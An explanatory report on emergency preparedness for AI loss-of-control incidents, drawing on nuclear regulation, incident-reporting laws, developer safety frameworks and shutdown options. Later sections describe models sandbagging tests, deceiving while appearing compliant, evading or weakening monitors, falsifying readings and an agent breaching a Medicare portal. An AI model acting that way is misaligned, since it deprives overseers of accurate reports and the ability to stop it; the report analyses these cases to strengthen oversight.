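# Emergency Preparedness and Recovery for AI Failures That May Be Unrecoverable

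## What dangerous plants must plan for after their barriers fail

Emergency preparedness is the branch of safety regulation that deals with what happens after prevention fails. Operators of nuclear reactors, large chemical works and big dams must show how people outside the site would stay safe if the site's own protections failed. Under the strictest rules, they must show this before they may start operating. They do so in an emergency plan, which sets out roles, triggers, actions and equipment in advance. The offsite part of the plan covers everything outside the operator's premises and authority. It is usually the difficult part because the people who would carry it out, such as police, county officials, hospital staff and broadcasters, do not work for the operator.

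Advanced AI raises a similar question. A developer might lose control of a model, or a model might do damage in other people's systems, and somebody would then have to notice, stop it and repair what it broke. Nuclear regulation is the most developed precedent for this kind of planning, but much of it depends on facts about reactors that may not hold for AI.

### Five levels of defence

Nuclear engineers organise safety around defence in depth, which means successive layers of protection, each meant to work when the one before it has failed. The classic account is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In a water-cooled reactor, four physical barriers hold back the radioactive material: the fuel matrix, the cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment. Defence in depth has five levels.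 The first four are meant to protect these barriers and limit what gets past them, and the fifth is meant to protect the public after a significant release.

- **Level 1** prevents abnormal operation, through cautious design, wide safety margins, proven materials and trained staff.
- **Level 2** catches deviations early. Control systems and relief valves bring the plant back to normal before it reaches its protection limits.
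- **Level 3** handles the accidents that designers foresaw, such as a broken coolant pipe. Duplicate, physically separate safety systems start automatically and keep the core from damage.
- **Level 4** is for severe accidents beyond that design. Operators use whatever they have, including any source of fresh water, and their main aim is to save the containment.
- **Level 5** is the offsite emergency response. Public authorities measure radiation, tell people to shelter or leave, and control food.

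The IAEA's more recent guide, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024), keeps the five levels. Countries differ on whether a severe accident that leaves the fuel largely intact belongs to the third level or the fourth, but offsite protective actions belong to the fifth in either case.

Offsite planning, the fifth level, is needed only if the first four fail. The IAEA group wrote that even where operators expect their earlier measures to succeed, dismissing offsite plans would be "inconsistent with defence in depth". This is presumably because confidence in the earlier levels rests on analysis that may be wrong. The group listed several things that probability studies capture poorly, including safety culture, software reliability, some kinds of human error and faults with a common cause. A fire or an earthquake can start an accident and also disable the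 equipment meant to deal with it. Offsite plans based on the earlier analysis would give no protection if that analysis was wrong, so Level 5 planners start by assuming that a release has occurred.

The IAEA group ruled out using accident management to excuse design deficiencies at earlier levels, or using the existence of several layers to justify running a plant with one missing. Prevention comes first because a plant's behaviour is easier to predict and correct while the plant is still close to normal operation.

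The plant's design must also make the emergency response feasible. Under the international requirements collected in the IAEA guide, accidents that the designers foresaw should require no offsite protective action. For worse accidents, actions limited in time and area must be enough, and there must be sufficient time to take them. Where no response could be in time, regulators ask for the practical elimination of the accident itself. Much of the time to respond comes from the physics of severe accidents, most of which develop slowly. Operators generally have a substantial period after the first fault before they can no longer prevent core damage.

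### From Three Mile Island to the 1980 rule

Early versions of defence in depth had only three levels and stopped at the plant's engineered safety systems. After accidents, the concept was extended beyond them. In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted severely, and that June the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) formally began to reconsider emergency planning. It published proposals in September and December, held four regional workshops, received more than 200 comment letters, and issued its final rule on 19 August 1980. Cutchin (1980), a lawyer for the NRC's staff, sent the text three days later to the board hearing the Susquehanna plant's licence case.

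The Commission said in the rule that good siting and engineering were not enough without a way to protect people during an accident. It also concluded that trouble inside a plant changes how outside authorities behave even when little radiation escapes. President Carter meanwhile gave federal responsibility for offsite planning to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), according to a 2011 fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

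The 1980 rule applied to reactors that were already running. If the NRC found serious deficiencies in the emergency planning around a plant and nobody corrected them within four months, it would decide whether to shut the plant down, and it could order an immediate shutdown where public safety required one. Some commenters objected that this gave states and counties a veto over nuclear power. The NRC admitted that inaction by local governments might affect some reactors, but answered that those governments already had comparable powers through zoning and electricity rate regulation. It conceded that a zoning decision generally happens once, while emergency planning requires local governments to renew their commitment periodically.

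### What the rule requires in 2026

The current rule is section 50.47 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Emergency plans*, as of 13 July 2026). Before the NRC issues an initial operating licence for a power reactor, it must find "reasonable assurance" that responders "can and will" take adequate steps to protect people in a radiological emergency. The NRC must make the same finding before it issues a combined licence, which covers construction and operation, but not before it renews a licence.

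The phrase "can and will" covers both whether the sirens, staff and evacuation routes exist and whether people will act as planned. An operator cannot settle the second question alone, because the answer depends mostly on what other people do.

FEMA and the NRC, the nuclear regulator, share the job of judging emergency plans for nuclear plants. FEMA assesses whether state and local plans are adequate and whether there is reasonable assurance that officials can implement them, mainly by reviewing the plans themselves. The NRC assesses the operator's onsite plan, reviews FEMA's conclusions and makes the overall finding. In a licensing hearing, FEMA's view is a rebuttable presumption, meaning it stands unless someone brings strong enough evidence against it. This arrangement lets the NRC rely on FEMA's expertise in evacuation while keeping the licensing decision for itself.

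Sixteen planning standards spell out what an adequate plan contains. The grouping below is by function; the numbers are those of the regulation.

| Function | What the plan must provide | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and resources | Duties for the operator and for state and local bodies; adequate staffing at all times; arrangements for outside help; facilities and equipment; trained planners who maintain the plan | 1, 2, 3, 8, 16 |
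| Classification and assessment | A standard scale of emergencies with measurable triggers; equipment to monitor offsite consequences | 4, 9 |
| Notification | Procedures to alert authorities, responders and the public; prompt communication between organisations; advance information for residents | 5, 6, 7 |
| Protective actions | Options for evacuation, sheltering and potassium iodide tablets; evacuation time estimates; exposure limits for emergency workers; medical care for contaminated casualties | 10, 11, 12 |
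| Recovery | General plans for recovery and re-entry | 13 |
| Exercises and training | Periodic exercises and drills, correction of the faults they expose, and training for responders | 14, 15 |

The standard on protective actions is long and specific, and even requires periodic updates to evacuation time estimates, while the one on recovery is a single short sentence. That is probably acceptable for a reactor, because officials can plan the clean-up over months once people are out of danger, but it leaves the nuclear rule with little guidance on restoring what an emergency has damaged.

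Under Standard 4, on classification, state and local plans must rely on information from the operator to determine the minimum first response. This makes sense because nobody outside the plant has better instruments, but it means the offsite response depends on the quality of the operator's readings and its willingness to share them.

An applicant that misses a standard may still receive a licence if it persuades the Commission that the deficiency is not significant for that plant, that it has taken or will promptly take adequate interim measures, or that another compelling reason justifies operation.

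### Planning zones, and how the duty shrinks

Section 50.47 defines two zones that emergency plans must cover. The plume exposure zone has a radius of about 10 miles (16 km). A passing radioactive cloud could harm people there directly, so the plan has to cover evacuation and sheltering. The ingestion zone reaches about 50 miles (80 km), and the concern there is contaminated water, crops and livestock. The exact boundaries depend on local conditions such as population, terrain, access routes and jurisdictions.

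American nuclear plant operators and counties prepare evacuations for the area within 10 miles of a plant, a limit the Union of Concerned Scientists calls arbitrary. During the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the US government urged Americans within 50 miles of the plant to leave. The group said that more than 250,000 people lived within 10 miles of the Indian Point plant in New York, which was then still running, and 17 million lived within 50 miles. It wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to require plans for a larger area, based on an assessment of each site.

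Fukushima is good evidence that officials in a real emergency will act beyond the 10-mile zone if they are worried enough, but weaker evidence that a detailed plan to move 17 million people would be worth having. It is more defensible to see the zone as the area where preparation has to be complete in advance, and from which a response can expand.

Planning requirements also shrink as the hazard does. A new reactor may load fuel and run tests at up to 5 percent of its rated thermal power before any federal agency has reviewed the offsite plans. At that stage, the NRC assesses only the onsite plan and a few of its offsite aspects, such as communication with local responders and medical care for the injured. If the plume exposure zone does not extend beyond the site boundary, the standards for offsite radiological plans and the FEMA review do not apply.

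A separate provision, section 50.160, offers an alternative to the sixteen standards for small modular reactors, reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and certain non-power facilities. It specifies the response capabilities an operator must have but prescribes less about how to get them. On 1 July, the NRC (2026) proposed opening this alternative to every type of reactor, with zones that fit each facility's design. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that the proposal would loosen requirements on pre-operational exercises, public alert systems and changes to plans. It would keep the "reasonable assurance" finding and the ability to extend a response beyond the zone.

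Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), and the NRC's chairman was aiming for a Commission review of the final rule around the turn of the year. The proposal had evidently not become final by late October, when Hale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) reported that a different, narrower rule was the first major change to reactor regulation finalised under the same executive order.

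This trend is in some tension with the original doctrine. The IAEA maintains that all levels of defence in depth apply to small modular reactors, with specific measures graded case by case. American law already lets a plant go without a formal offsite emergency plan if the calculated hazard stays within the site boundary. That is reasonable if the calculation is right, but the fifth level exists largely for cases where such calculations are wrong.

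### When local governments refuse

Since the licence depends on what states and counties would do, a county that opposes a reactor can try to stop it by refusing to plan. The NRC amended Section 50.47 in 1987, after local officials had refused to plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, so that an applicant can still get a licence in this situation. The applicant must show that its failure to meet the standards results wholly or substantially from the refusal, and that it has made a sustained, good-faith effort to get the governments to cooperate, including giving them copies of its plan. Its plan must also provide reasonable assurance of public safety. The NRC judges the plan against the same standards, but makes allowance for the elements that only a government could supply.

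The NRC assumes that, in a real emergency, state and local officials would "exercise their best efforts to protect the health and safety of the public", and it may presume that they would generally follow the utility's plan. Opponents can rebut that presumption, for example by producing a timely and adequate government plan that officials would actually use. *Regulations, Guidance, and Generic Communications*, the NRC's web guide to these requirements, calls this provision the "Realism Rule".

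The name is partly fair, since officials who boycott planning meetings would be unlikely to ignore a radioactive cloud. But a sheriff who has never seen or practiced the evacuation plan will carry it out badly, even if willing to help. The presumption also holds only if officials already have the authority, vehicles and staff that the plan calls for, and know that the job is theirs.

### Chemical plants and dams

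The European Union's Seveso III directive of 2012, named after the Italian town contaminated by a dioxin release in 1976, requires emergency plans for the sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances. The operator writes an internal plan and the public authorities write an external one, and both must be tested at least every three years. An authority may waive the external plan if the operator's safety report supports doing so, but it must give its reasons.

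American chemical law changed after December 1984, when toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 created local committees that write emergency plans for the areas around hazardous facilities, and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 led to a rule requiring operators to analyse a worst-case release. Neither law requires a federal finding that the offsite plan would work before a plant may operate, so the nuclear rule remains the stricter model.

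The rules for dams are closer to those for nuclear plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses most non-federal hydropower in the United States, requires an emergency action plan before a new reservoir is first filled. An owner can get an exemption by showing that no reasonably foreseeable emergency at the dam would endanger life, health or property.

### What changes when the hazard is an AI model

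Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raise comparable worries. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. Running a trained model is called inference. Some developers are trying to build superintelligence, AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, including strategy and persuasion.

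Among AI failures, loss of control most resembles a breached containment. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. These two cases call for very different plans. Preparation could make regaining control less costly when it is still possible. If it is impossible, the failure is unrecoverable, meaning that no available action would restore human control or reverse the losses that matter most.

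Three features of reactors make the nuclear duty workable. The first is that a reactor stays in one place, so planners can work out years ahead which roads, sirens and county officials they will need. An AI model's weights, by contrast, are a file that can be copied. An operator may run copies in several data centres at once in ordinary service, and a stolen or escaped copy could be running on unidentified hardware in a country whose government does not know about the plan.

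The second is a bounded area of harm. A core holds a finite amount of radioactive material, and the dose generally falls with distance and time. Fukushima showed that the boundary can be further out than planners assumed, but people were still arguing over a distance, 10 miles or 50. Harm that travels through computer networks doesn't fall with distance in the same way. A hospital on another continent may be more exposed than the office next door, so planners couldn't decide whom to warn by drawing a radius around the developer's building.

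Finally, radioactive material cannot plan against the responders. Nuclear planning does take account of hostile people, and changes that the NRC finalised in 2011 require emergency exercises to include simulated attacks on plants. But a plume goes where the wind takes it, whatever the county has decided to do, so operators can safely publish how they will alert residents and what residents should do first, as standard 7 requires. An AI system that was working to stay in operation could read the same information. It might also be able to falsify the readings that every authority outside the company would rely on under an arrangement like standard 4.

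## Recognising, declaring and reporting an AI emergency

An emergency plan has no effect until somebody declares an emergency, and the people best placed to declare one usually have reasons to wait. Nuclear regulators therefore fix the conditions for a declaration in advance and set a time limit. The NRC's *Appendix E to Part 50*, which supplements the sixteen planning standards, contains the details. The account below follows its text as of 26 August 2026.

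### Four classes and a 15-minute clock

Nuclear plant operators must sort emergencies into four classes. The lowest, notification of unusual events, covers a possible weakening of the plant's safety with no release that would require an offsite response. An alert means that safety has degraded substantially, or may have. A site area emergency means that functions that protect the public have failed or probably will. A general emergency means actual or imminent core damage with a possible loss of containment, and the operator then recommends evacuation or sheltering to the authorities. Each higher class activates more of the emergency organisation.

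A plant moves from one class to the next when it meets an emergency action level, a condition that operators can check against their instruments. The NRC's examples include containment pressure, the response of the emergency cooling system, and radiation readings on and off the site. Action levels for power reactors must also cover armed attack.

Once the control room has indications that a nuclear plant has passed an action level, the operator has 15 minutes to assess the situation, classify it and declare the emergency. The NRC explicitly says that operators may not spend this time trying to restore the plant to avoid declaring. The operator then has another 15 minutes to notify state and local agencies, and must notify the NRC immediately after that, no later than one hour after the declaration. Sirens and other alert systems should be able to give nearly everyone in the plume zone a first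 warning within about 15 minutes of an urgent call to officials. If officials decided at once to sound the alarm, residents would therefore hear about the emergency roughly 45 minutes after the readings appeared.

The main reason to fix triggers in advance is that the person in charge may hesitate to declare an emergency. Declaring one is public and expensive, the readings are often ambiguous, and staff may believe they are minutes from a fix. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny, records that the accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. and that the station manager declared a general emergency at 7:24. With action levels, people debate the threshold for an emergency months or years earlier, when nobody is under pressure and county officials can take part.

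An applicant must agree its initial action levels with state and local governments, get the NRC's approval, and review the levels with those governments every year. Replacing the whole scheme requires a licence amendment. These requirements prevent an operator from quietly raising a threshold after an embarrassing false alarm.

Fixed triggers only catch events that someone anticipated. NEI 99-01, the American nuclear industry's standard scheme of action levels, therefore lets the emergency director declare any of the four emergency classes on judgement alone. But the director can't use judgement to withhold a declaration that the triggers require. This arrangement seems right for AI too, because any list of triggers would certainly be incomplete.

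### What an AI action level could measure

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and developers did not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best. The report recommended that governments work with developers to set a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly.

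One candidate for a scale comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) took 12 loss-of-control scenarios from the literature and placed each on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They ended up with three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. It falls below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events.
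- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, and ends in human extinction.

The scale is useful for deciding what to plan for. A company needs procedures for deviations, a country needs an emergency plan for bounded loss of control, and strict loss of control is an unrecoverable failure. Stix and colleagues also hoped that clearer degrees would reduce false alarms over events that fall short of loss of control, because false alarms could make officials sceptical of the whole subject. But the degrees describe how an event turns out, and a duty engineer who sees an agent (an AI system that takes actions on its own) do something strange on a server can't yet know whether it will be easy to contain. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a stand-in for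 severity, and that is known only long after the engineer has to decide how to respond. The degrees are therefore not action levels, although action levels could be designed to predict them.

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, came closer to something that a duty officer could use. They wrote a flowchart of eight criteria that sorts an incident into one of three outcomes: escalation to an international response, an alert that shares information or offers help, or no action. Three of them concern how much harm has occurred, whether the incident is spreading across borders and whether the harm can be reversed, but an earlier criterion can bypass all of these. An incident goes straight to escalation if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

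- Has a model given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon?
- Have the weights of a model that would significantly help people do harm left the developer's control, without confirmed containment?
- Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system or a network of agents?

The last question is well worded because a developer that is unsure whether it can stop a model has to answer yes, which puts the burden on the developer to show that it still has control. The Gomez team borrowed the idea of automatic triggers from the World Health Organization's rules, under which even a single case of smallpox, wild poliovirus, SARS or a new human influenza subtype must always be reported. For other diseases, health officials ask four questions, including whether the event is serious and whether it could spread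 internationally. If the answer to at least two is yes, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours, even if they have not confirmed the cause.

Combining the nuclear classes with these triggers gives a rough idea of what an AI scale might look like. No regulator has adopted such a scale, and the entries are illustrations.

| Class | Example of a trigger | Who hears | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
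| Unusual event | An agent acts outside its permissions and the developer confirms that it has stopped | The developer's duty officer | Staff preserve the logs and look for the same fault elsewhere |
| Alert | A model evades a monitor, or enters a system that belongs to somebody else | The regulator and the system's owner | A response team assembles and cuts the model's permissions |
| Developer emergency | Weights leave the developer's systems, or the developer cannot confirm that it can stop a model | The national government, which informs others | The developer begins shutdown; cloud companies and other developers start looking for copies |
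| General emergency | Copies keep running outside the developer's control, or critical services fail | Infrastructure operators and the public | Governments take protective action |

Such triggers would probably have to use measurements of the model's surroundings. Stix and colleagues thought that researchers understand models' capabilities and tendencies too poorly to build near-term policy on them. They recommended that policymakers look instead at where a system is deployed, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. They meant this as advice on prevention, but the same facts suit an action level, because a company can record them continuously and use them to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent used a credential outside its task.

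Someone also needs the authority to declare an emergency. At a nuclear plant, this person must be on shift, and the operator must show by a detailed analysis that on-shift emergency staff have no other duties that would interfere. A developer could appoint a duty officer on the same terms, with the power to declare any class of emergency without first reaching an executive. But much of what goes wrong with a model happens outside the developer's own operations. A customer may be running the agent, and the victim may be a third party with no idea that an AI is involved. A model with openly published weights may have no operator. An AI scheme would therefore need a second route for governments, cloud companies and victims to report what they see and oblige the developer to classify it. Somani and colleagues proposed disclosure channels and legal protection for developers' employees who raise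 the alarm, which would help when the developer hesitates to act.

The response after each declaration is the least developed part of the process. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that very little work addresses what to do once an AI system is outside human control, compared with the work on preventing that loss of control.

### Where the scales and the data fall short

Gomez and colleagues tested their flowchart on ten documented incidents and some invented variations, asking at each step what evidence would have been available and when. This was a desk exercise by the flowchart's designers, so it shows little about how well the scheme would perform in a real emergency. It is better evidence of where such schemes fail, because the failures appeared even in favourable conditions.

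Rules that wait for confirmed harm did badly. A developer that discovers its model weights have been stolen cannot see what the thieves do next, and by the time anyone confirms an injury, containment may be impossible. Thresholds copied from legal texts were too hard to apply quickly. The EU's AI Act, for example, counts certain infringements of fundamental rights as serious incidents. That test is reasonable for a court with several months to decide, but unusable for an engineer responding at three in the morning. The proposed remedy was to agree beforehand on measurable stand-ins, called action levels.

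The severity scales lacked adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm, and had no practical way to rate an incident as more serious because it affected children. Gomez and colleagues also thought definitions for loss of control were less mature than those for weapons or cyberattacks. When a rating is uncertain, they advise starting with the worst plausible case and revising it later, because downgrading early gives up options that responders may not get back. They expect that officials can judge within hours whether an incident is contained, but will need days or weeks to judge whether anyone has regained control.

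Some emergencies can be recognised only as a pattern across incidents. The Pravda network, a Russian disinformation operation, published around 3.6 million articles a year, and a 2025 audit found major chatbots repeating its claims as fact. The AI Incident Database, the largest public collection of AI incidents, holds four entries on the operation. Intelligence analysts and journalists connected them; according to Gomez and colleagues, no developer's own systems gave any signal. European financial regulation addresses a simpler version of this problem by requiring banks and other firms to check every month for small incidents with the same apparent root cause, and to treat them as one major incident if together they cross the thresholds within six months. AI regulation has no such rule, and one that worked across companies would require competitors to share incident data in a common format.

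A company could raise an alarm based on its own logs, but public data is currently too slow and incomplete for detecting emergencies that no single company can see. The OECD's automated news monitor takes one to four days to process an event, and most entries in the AI Incident Database arrive weeks or months late. At the last count that Gomez and colleagues cite, only 214 of more than 750 incidents in the database had labels from a standard harm taxonomy. More than a third of recent incidents had no identifiable developer.

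### What the law requires, and how fast

Three sets of rules oblige developers of frontier models to report incidents, or soon will.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers four kinds of event: tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or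 over a billion dollars in property damage, from one incident.

Only the deception clause applies before anyone has been hurt. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the theft clause would not require the developer to report it until somebody was injured. Gomez and colleagues count this among the law's main flaws, along with the lack of any duty to report near misses.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred.

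The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm and start when the developer learns of its model's involvement. The Code handles stolen weights better than California does, because signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying itself out of the developer's systems, within five days if there is a reasonable likelihood that the model was involved. Developers need to include near misses only as background in a report on a more serious incident, so the EU's AI Office may receive them in a four-weekly update, or in a final report up to 60 days after the company has resolved the incident.

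| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear, declaration | Indications that the plant has passed an action level | 15 minutes | The operator's own emergency organisation |
| US nuclear, notification | The declaration | 15 minutes; at most 1 hour for the NRC | State and local agencies, then the NRC |
| SB 53, imminent danger to life | Discovery | 24 hours | An appropriate authority |
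| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | Discovery | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours | New York State |
| EU Code, disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 days | EU AI Office |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | As above | 5 days | EU AI Office |
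| EU Code, death | As above | 10 days | EU AI Office |
| EU Code, other serious harm | As above | 15 days | EU AI Office |

Comparing the fifteen-day AI deadline with the fifteen-minute nuclear call is slightly unfair, because the call exists to get people out of their houses. American reactor operators also file written event reports, usually within 60 days, so that the regulator can learn what went wrong. Most AI deadlines resemble the deadlines for those reports. The main gap is that AI law has almost no equivalent of the call. California's 24-hour rule comes closest, but it applies only when the developer already knows that lives are in danger.

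Other fields show that faster reporting of digital incidents is practical. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, companies in critical sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The early warning can be short and partly wrong, since the later reports will correct it. An AI developer could report an emergency in similar stages.

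Fast reporting matters most when an incident is still spreading and someone who hears about it could block it. An AI agent moving from one organisation's network to the next would often meet this condition. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, attackers had access for about 14 months before anyone noticed, and compromised updates reached roughly 18,000 organisations, so a few days' delay in reporting would have changed little. The NotPetya malware of 2017 struck almost simultaneously across shared infrastructure, too quickly for any notification rule to help, and caused more than $10 billion of damage.

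### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

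The three sets of rules probably would not have got the news to Canberra any sooner. Nobody seems to have died or been injured, so most of California's definition would not apply, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force. The breach might have counted as a cyberattack under the EU Code, which sets a five-day limit for reporting, but the report would have gone to Brussels. Each set of rules requires the developer to inform the government that wrote it, but none requires the developer to inform the owner of the affected system, wherever that owner is. The owner is the one who can change the passwords, check the records and warn patients.

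A delay of this length can also arise because a company takes months to notice what its agent did, or because it notices quickly but takes months to tell anyone. Every AI deadline in the table runs from discovery, awareness or determination, so these deadlines only address the second kind of delay. The nuclear deadline starts running earlier, when indications are available to the operators, whether or not they have understood them. Under the same rule, an AI developer whose logs showed the breach in June would be late from June onwards, which would give developers a strong reason to read their logs.

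### What developers have promised to do

Developers' safety frameworks might fill some of these gaps, but their main purpose is to help decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release, and they cover much less about what happens after something goes wrong. The 2025 editions can be checked against the six main functions of an emergency plan: roles, triggers, notification, protective action, recovery and exercises.

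The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the most material on emergencies. The company committed to preparing internal procedures for incidents such as a theft of weights or a severe jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), restricting access to a model if nothing else worked, and running exercises. The policy also named an officer responsible for carrying it out. These provisions at least outlined roles, protective action and exercises. The triggers were types of incident with no levels of severity, and the policy did not cover recovery or notifying outsiders during an incident. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development.

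OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is strongest on roles. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, an internal Safety Advisory Group can fast-track a review while its chair coordinates an immediate response with the company's leadership. The framework leaves the choice of response to them. It does not cover outside notification, recovery or exercises, although the first version, from 2023, promised safety drills at least once a year.

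Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 assigns decisions to internal councils and sets alert thresholds, but these thresholds concern dangerous capabilities found in testing. The framework goes further than OpenAI's on notification, because the company aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It sets no deadline for sharing this information and does not cover incident triggers, recovery or exercises.

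The pattern fits Somani and colleagues' 2025 finding that companies had not agreed on a consistent approach to escalation. Companies may have private internal procedures that fill some of the gaps, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. But private procedures are of limited use for offsite planning, because a state emergency office can't prepare for a call without knowing what would prompt it or what the caller would ask for.

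### When the instrument may be wrong

All of this assumes that the readings are roughly right. Reactor instruments can also mislead, and one made the accident at Three Mile Island worse. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the valve was shut, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Still, they could have worked out the valve's position from other readings, which would have been the same whether or not anyone was looking at them.

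An AI model may behave differently when it is being watched. Gomez and colleagues point to experiments in which models pursued other goals while appearing to comply, and to others in which models deliberately did badly on capability tests. They conclude that a single evaluation is too weak a basis for a trigger and that developers need to monitor behaviour continuously, across deployments. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that overseeing these models is getting more difficult and that no other method can yet fully replace reading their written reasoning. In October 2026, ABC News also reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

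This undermines the one clause in California's law that applies without an injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but it must first detect the deception, quite possibly with the same monitoring, so more skilful deception is less likely to be reported.

Under NEI 99-01, the nuclear industry's guidance on classifying emergencies, an unplanned loss of control room indications for 15 minutes or longer is an "unusual event", even if nothing else is wrong with the plant. An AI plan could treat the loss of monitoring in the same way, so that a gap in the logs or a disabled monitor would start the countdown to declaring an emergency, without anyone having to prove that the model had done harm. This would catch crude interference, but not a model that left the monitors running and hid its actions.

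To recognise an emergency, the developer needs evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as network traffic recorded on separate equipment, a cloud company's records of a customer's computing use, or complaints from the owners of other systems. An agent that had taken over a company's internal network could falsify some of this evidence, but it would be harder to falsify all of it at once, particularly the evidence held by other organisations.

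The NRC requires nuclear emergency plans to mention, without giving details, that a scheme exists for authenticating messages to offsite agencies. If the normal emergency line fails, operators must reach the NRC by commercial telephone or any other method that works. An AI emergency is more likely than a reactor accident to involve forged messages or a compromised network, so a developer and its government would need a way to confirm each other's identity that did not depend on the developer's own systems.

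More sensitive triggers would produce more false alarms. A company that declared an unusual event whenever a monitor stopped reporting would probably declare many in its first year, mostly because of ordinary software faults. Reactor operators and county officials can tolerate a sensitive lowest class because it requires very little of anyone offsite. AI developers and governments would have to agree beforehand on a similarly undemanding first response, or the duty officer would soon learn to delay declaring events.

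## Shutting down a model that is still on known hardware

Once an emergency has been declared, the obvious next step is to stop the model. This is easiest when the model is running on identifiable machines whose location and owner are known. A developer or government has a shutdown capability if it has the tested technical and legal ability to stop the model from running. Even in this case, a single switch isn't enough, because the most capable systems run across many computers at once (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026).

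*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from Brown University, examines how American authorities could stop a model by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. Cutting the electricity is the last of the six steps the paper describes.

### The six rungs

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses in order of escalation, ending with the least precise and most costly. The times below are rough estimates and assume that people already know which machines to look at.

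| Rung | Who acts | What stops | How long it might take | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | The developer, or the deployer (the firm using the model) | Nothing yet | Minutes with automatic alerts, weeks without | The model hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Revoking credentials and network access | Developer, cloud company | The model's access to other systems | Minutes to hours | The model has accounts that nobody knows about |
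| 3. Model shutdown | Developer | Copies that the developer runs | Hours, plus days to find the last copy | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Facility shutdown | Data centre operator | Some or all of the machines in the building | Hours with consent, days or more through a court | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | The building's outside connections, but not the model | Probably days | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
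| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | The building's outside electricity supply | Minutes for the switching, days or more for the order | Backup power takes over, or the model uses computers abroad |

Monitoring already misses a lot. Anthropic tested its automated monitor on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials. According to Axios, the monitor never caught 20 of the attacks, caught 12 some of the time, and caught only eight every time. It presumably does better against clumsier misbehaviour. The evaluation group METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which the company has patched.

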